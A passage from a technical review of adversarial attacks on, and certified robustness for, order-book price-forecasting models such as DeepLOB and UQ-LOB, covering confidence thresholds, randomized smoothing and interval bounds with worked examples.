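LOBERT's probabilities separate good forecasts from bad ones much better than DeepLOB's. At the shortest horizon, ten messages, DeepLOB gave its chosen class a probability of at least 0.9 on half of the inputs, but its F1 score on those inputs was only 0.48. An execution rule that relied on DeepLOB's probabilities would act on many poor forecasts even without an attacker.

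In *UQ-LOB*, Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) use a model that predicts both the size of the next price move, μ, and its likely error, σ. They measure confidence as |μ|/σ, and the program acts only when this ratio is large. They tested the model on 5.2 billion order-book events for seven cryptocurrencies. Its 68 percent ranges contained almost exactly 68 percent of outcomes, but its 95 percent ranges contained only about 90 to 91 percent, so outcomes outside them were nearly twice as common as predicted. Keeping only the most confident tenth of forecasts raised the average F1 score for rises and falls from 0.42 to 0.57 at a horizon of five seconds.

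Both groups ran their main experiments on unaltered data. An attacker can aim for a wrong forecast that is also confident, so high confidence is a sign of reliability only if nobody is trying to produce it. If a model gives a price rise a probability of 30 percent, an attacker has to raise the log-odds by 1.25 to pass a threshold of 60 percent and by 3.04 to pass one of 90 percent. To first order, the stricter threshold requires a perturbation 2.4 times as large, which makes the attack harder to carry out and easier to notice but does not rule it out.

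In UQ-LOB, an attacker could raise |μ|/σ by increasing the predicted move or reducing the predicted error. The model also bases each forecast on the outcomes of 15 recent windows, so a falsified feed could change those outcomes and distort the model's estimate of its own reliability. An attacker could instead make the model uncertain about everything, so that the program stops trading and misses opportunities.

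### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change a given forecast. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) similarly defines certifiable robustness as a prediction that is verifiably constant in a neighborhood of the input. The proof covers attacks that nobody has tried, so gradient masking cannot make a model look safer than it is.

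One method is randomized smoothing, which *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) explains. The program makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages the model's outputs. If the average probability of one class is at least p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

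σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the prediction. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0 for 50 percent, 1 for 84 percent and 2 for 97.7 percent.

The same mathematics can protect a trading threshold. Suppose the smoothed probability of a rise is 30 percent and the program buys above 60 percent. To trigger a purchase, a perturbation needs a length of at least

σ · (Φ⁻¹(0.6) − Φ⁻¹(0.3)) ≈ 0.78σ

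If the order for 75 shares from the earlier examples stays at one level throughout the window, it changes 100 entries by 0.05 each, so the change has length 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. To guarantee that this order cannot trigger the purchase, σ must be at least 0.64. With the same standard deviations as before (1,500 shares and $0.40), the noise would have a standard deviation of about 960 shares for every size and 26 cents for every price, in a book whose spread may be two cents. A model can average out much of this noise over 100 snapshots, but it may still miss a weak signal. A firm concerned only about added orders at existing prices could add noise only to the sizes.

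The input layout matters here too. In the earlier example of a single share offered at an empty price, the change in the sizes over 100 snapshots has a length of about 3.9 in the level layout, but only 0.007 if every price has its own column. A guarantee that easily covers this order in the per-price layout can therefore be useless against it in the level layout.

Smoothing also takes time. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, we can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least 99.3 percent. On the graphics processor that Linna and colleagues used, DeepLOB makes about 600 forecasts per second when it processes one input at a time, so 1,000 runs would take about 1.7 seconds. Running many copies at once would shorten the delay.

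Interval bounds give every input a range, from x − ε to x + ε, and calculate the range of possible values after each operation in the network, without random sampling. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the L∞ bound can change the forecast.

In a recurrent network, these ranges can widen at every step. For example, an LSTM cell's value stays at 1 if its forget gate is 0.95 and each snapshot adds 0.05. If perturbations could move the gate between 0.94 and 0.96 and the addition between 0.049 and 0.051, the calculated range after 100 snapshots would be 0.82 to 1.27. The real range may be much narrower, since the perturbation that raises the gate most may not be the one that raises the addition most. Failure to certify a forecast therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists.

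Researchers have extended certificates to several time-series tasks. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) applies smoothing to forecasts of several series at once, and does so after training, so the model doesn't need to be retrained. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) provides guarantees for probabilistic forecasts, but describes the formal study of their robustness as "still only at its beginning". *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) covers classification, and *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) covers anomaly detection. *Fortifying Time Series* cites a study of financial data by Li, Cui and colleagues, *Multivariate Financial Time-Series Prediction With Certified Robustness* (2020), so work on certified financial forecasts is about as old as Goldblum's attack.

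A certificate is useful only if the model is also accurate, because a model that always predicts "stationary" is robust at every ε. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of forecasts that are both correct and certified at a given ε. In the Helsinki order-book test by Wu and colleagues, this constant model would have a certified accuracy of 47 percent, which a useful certified model would have to beat.
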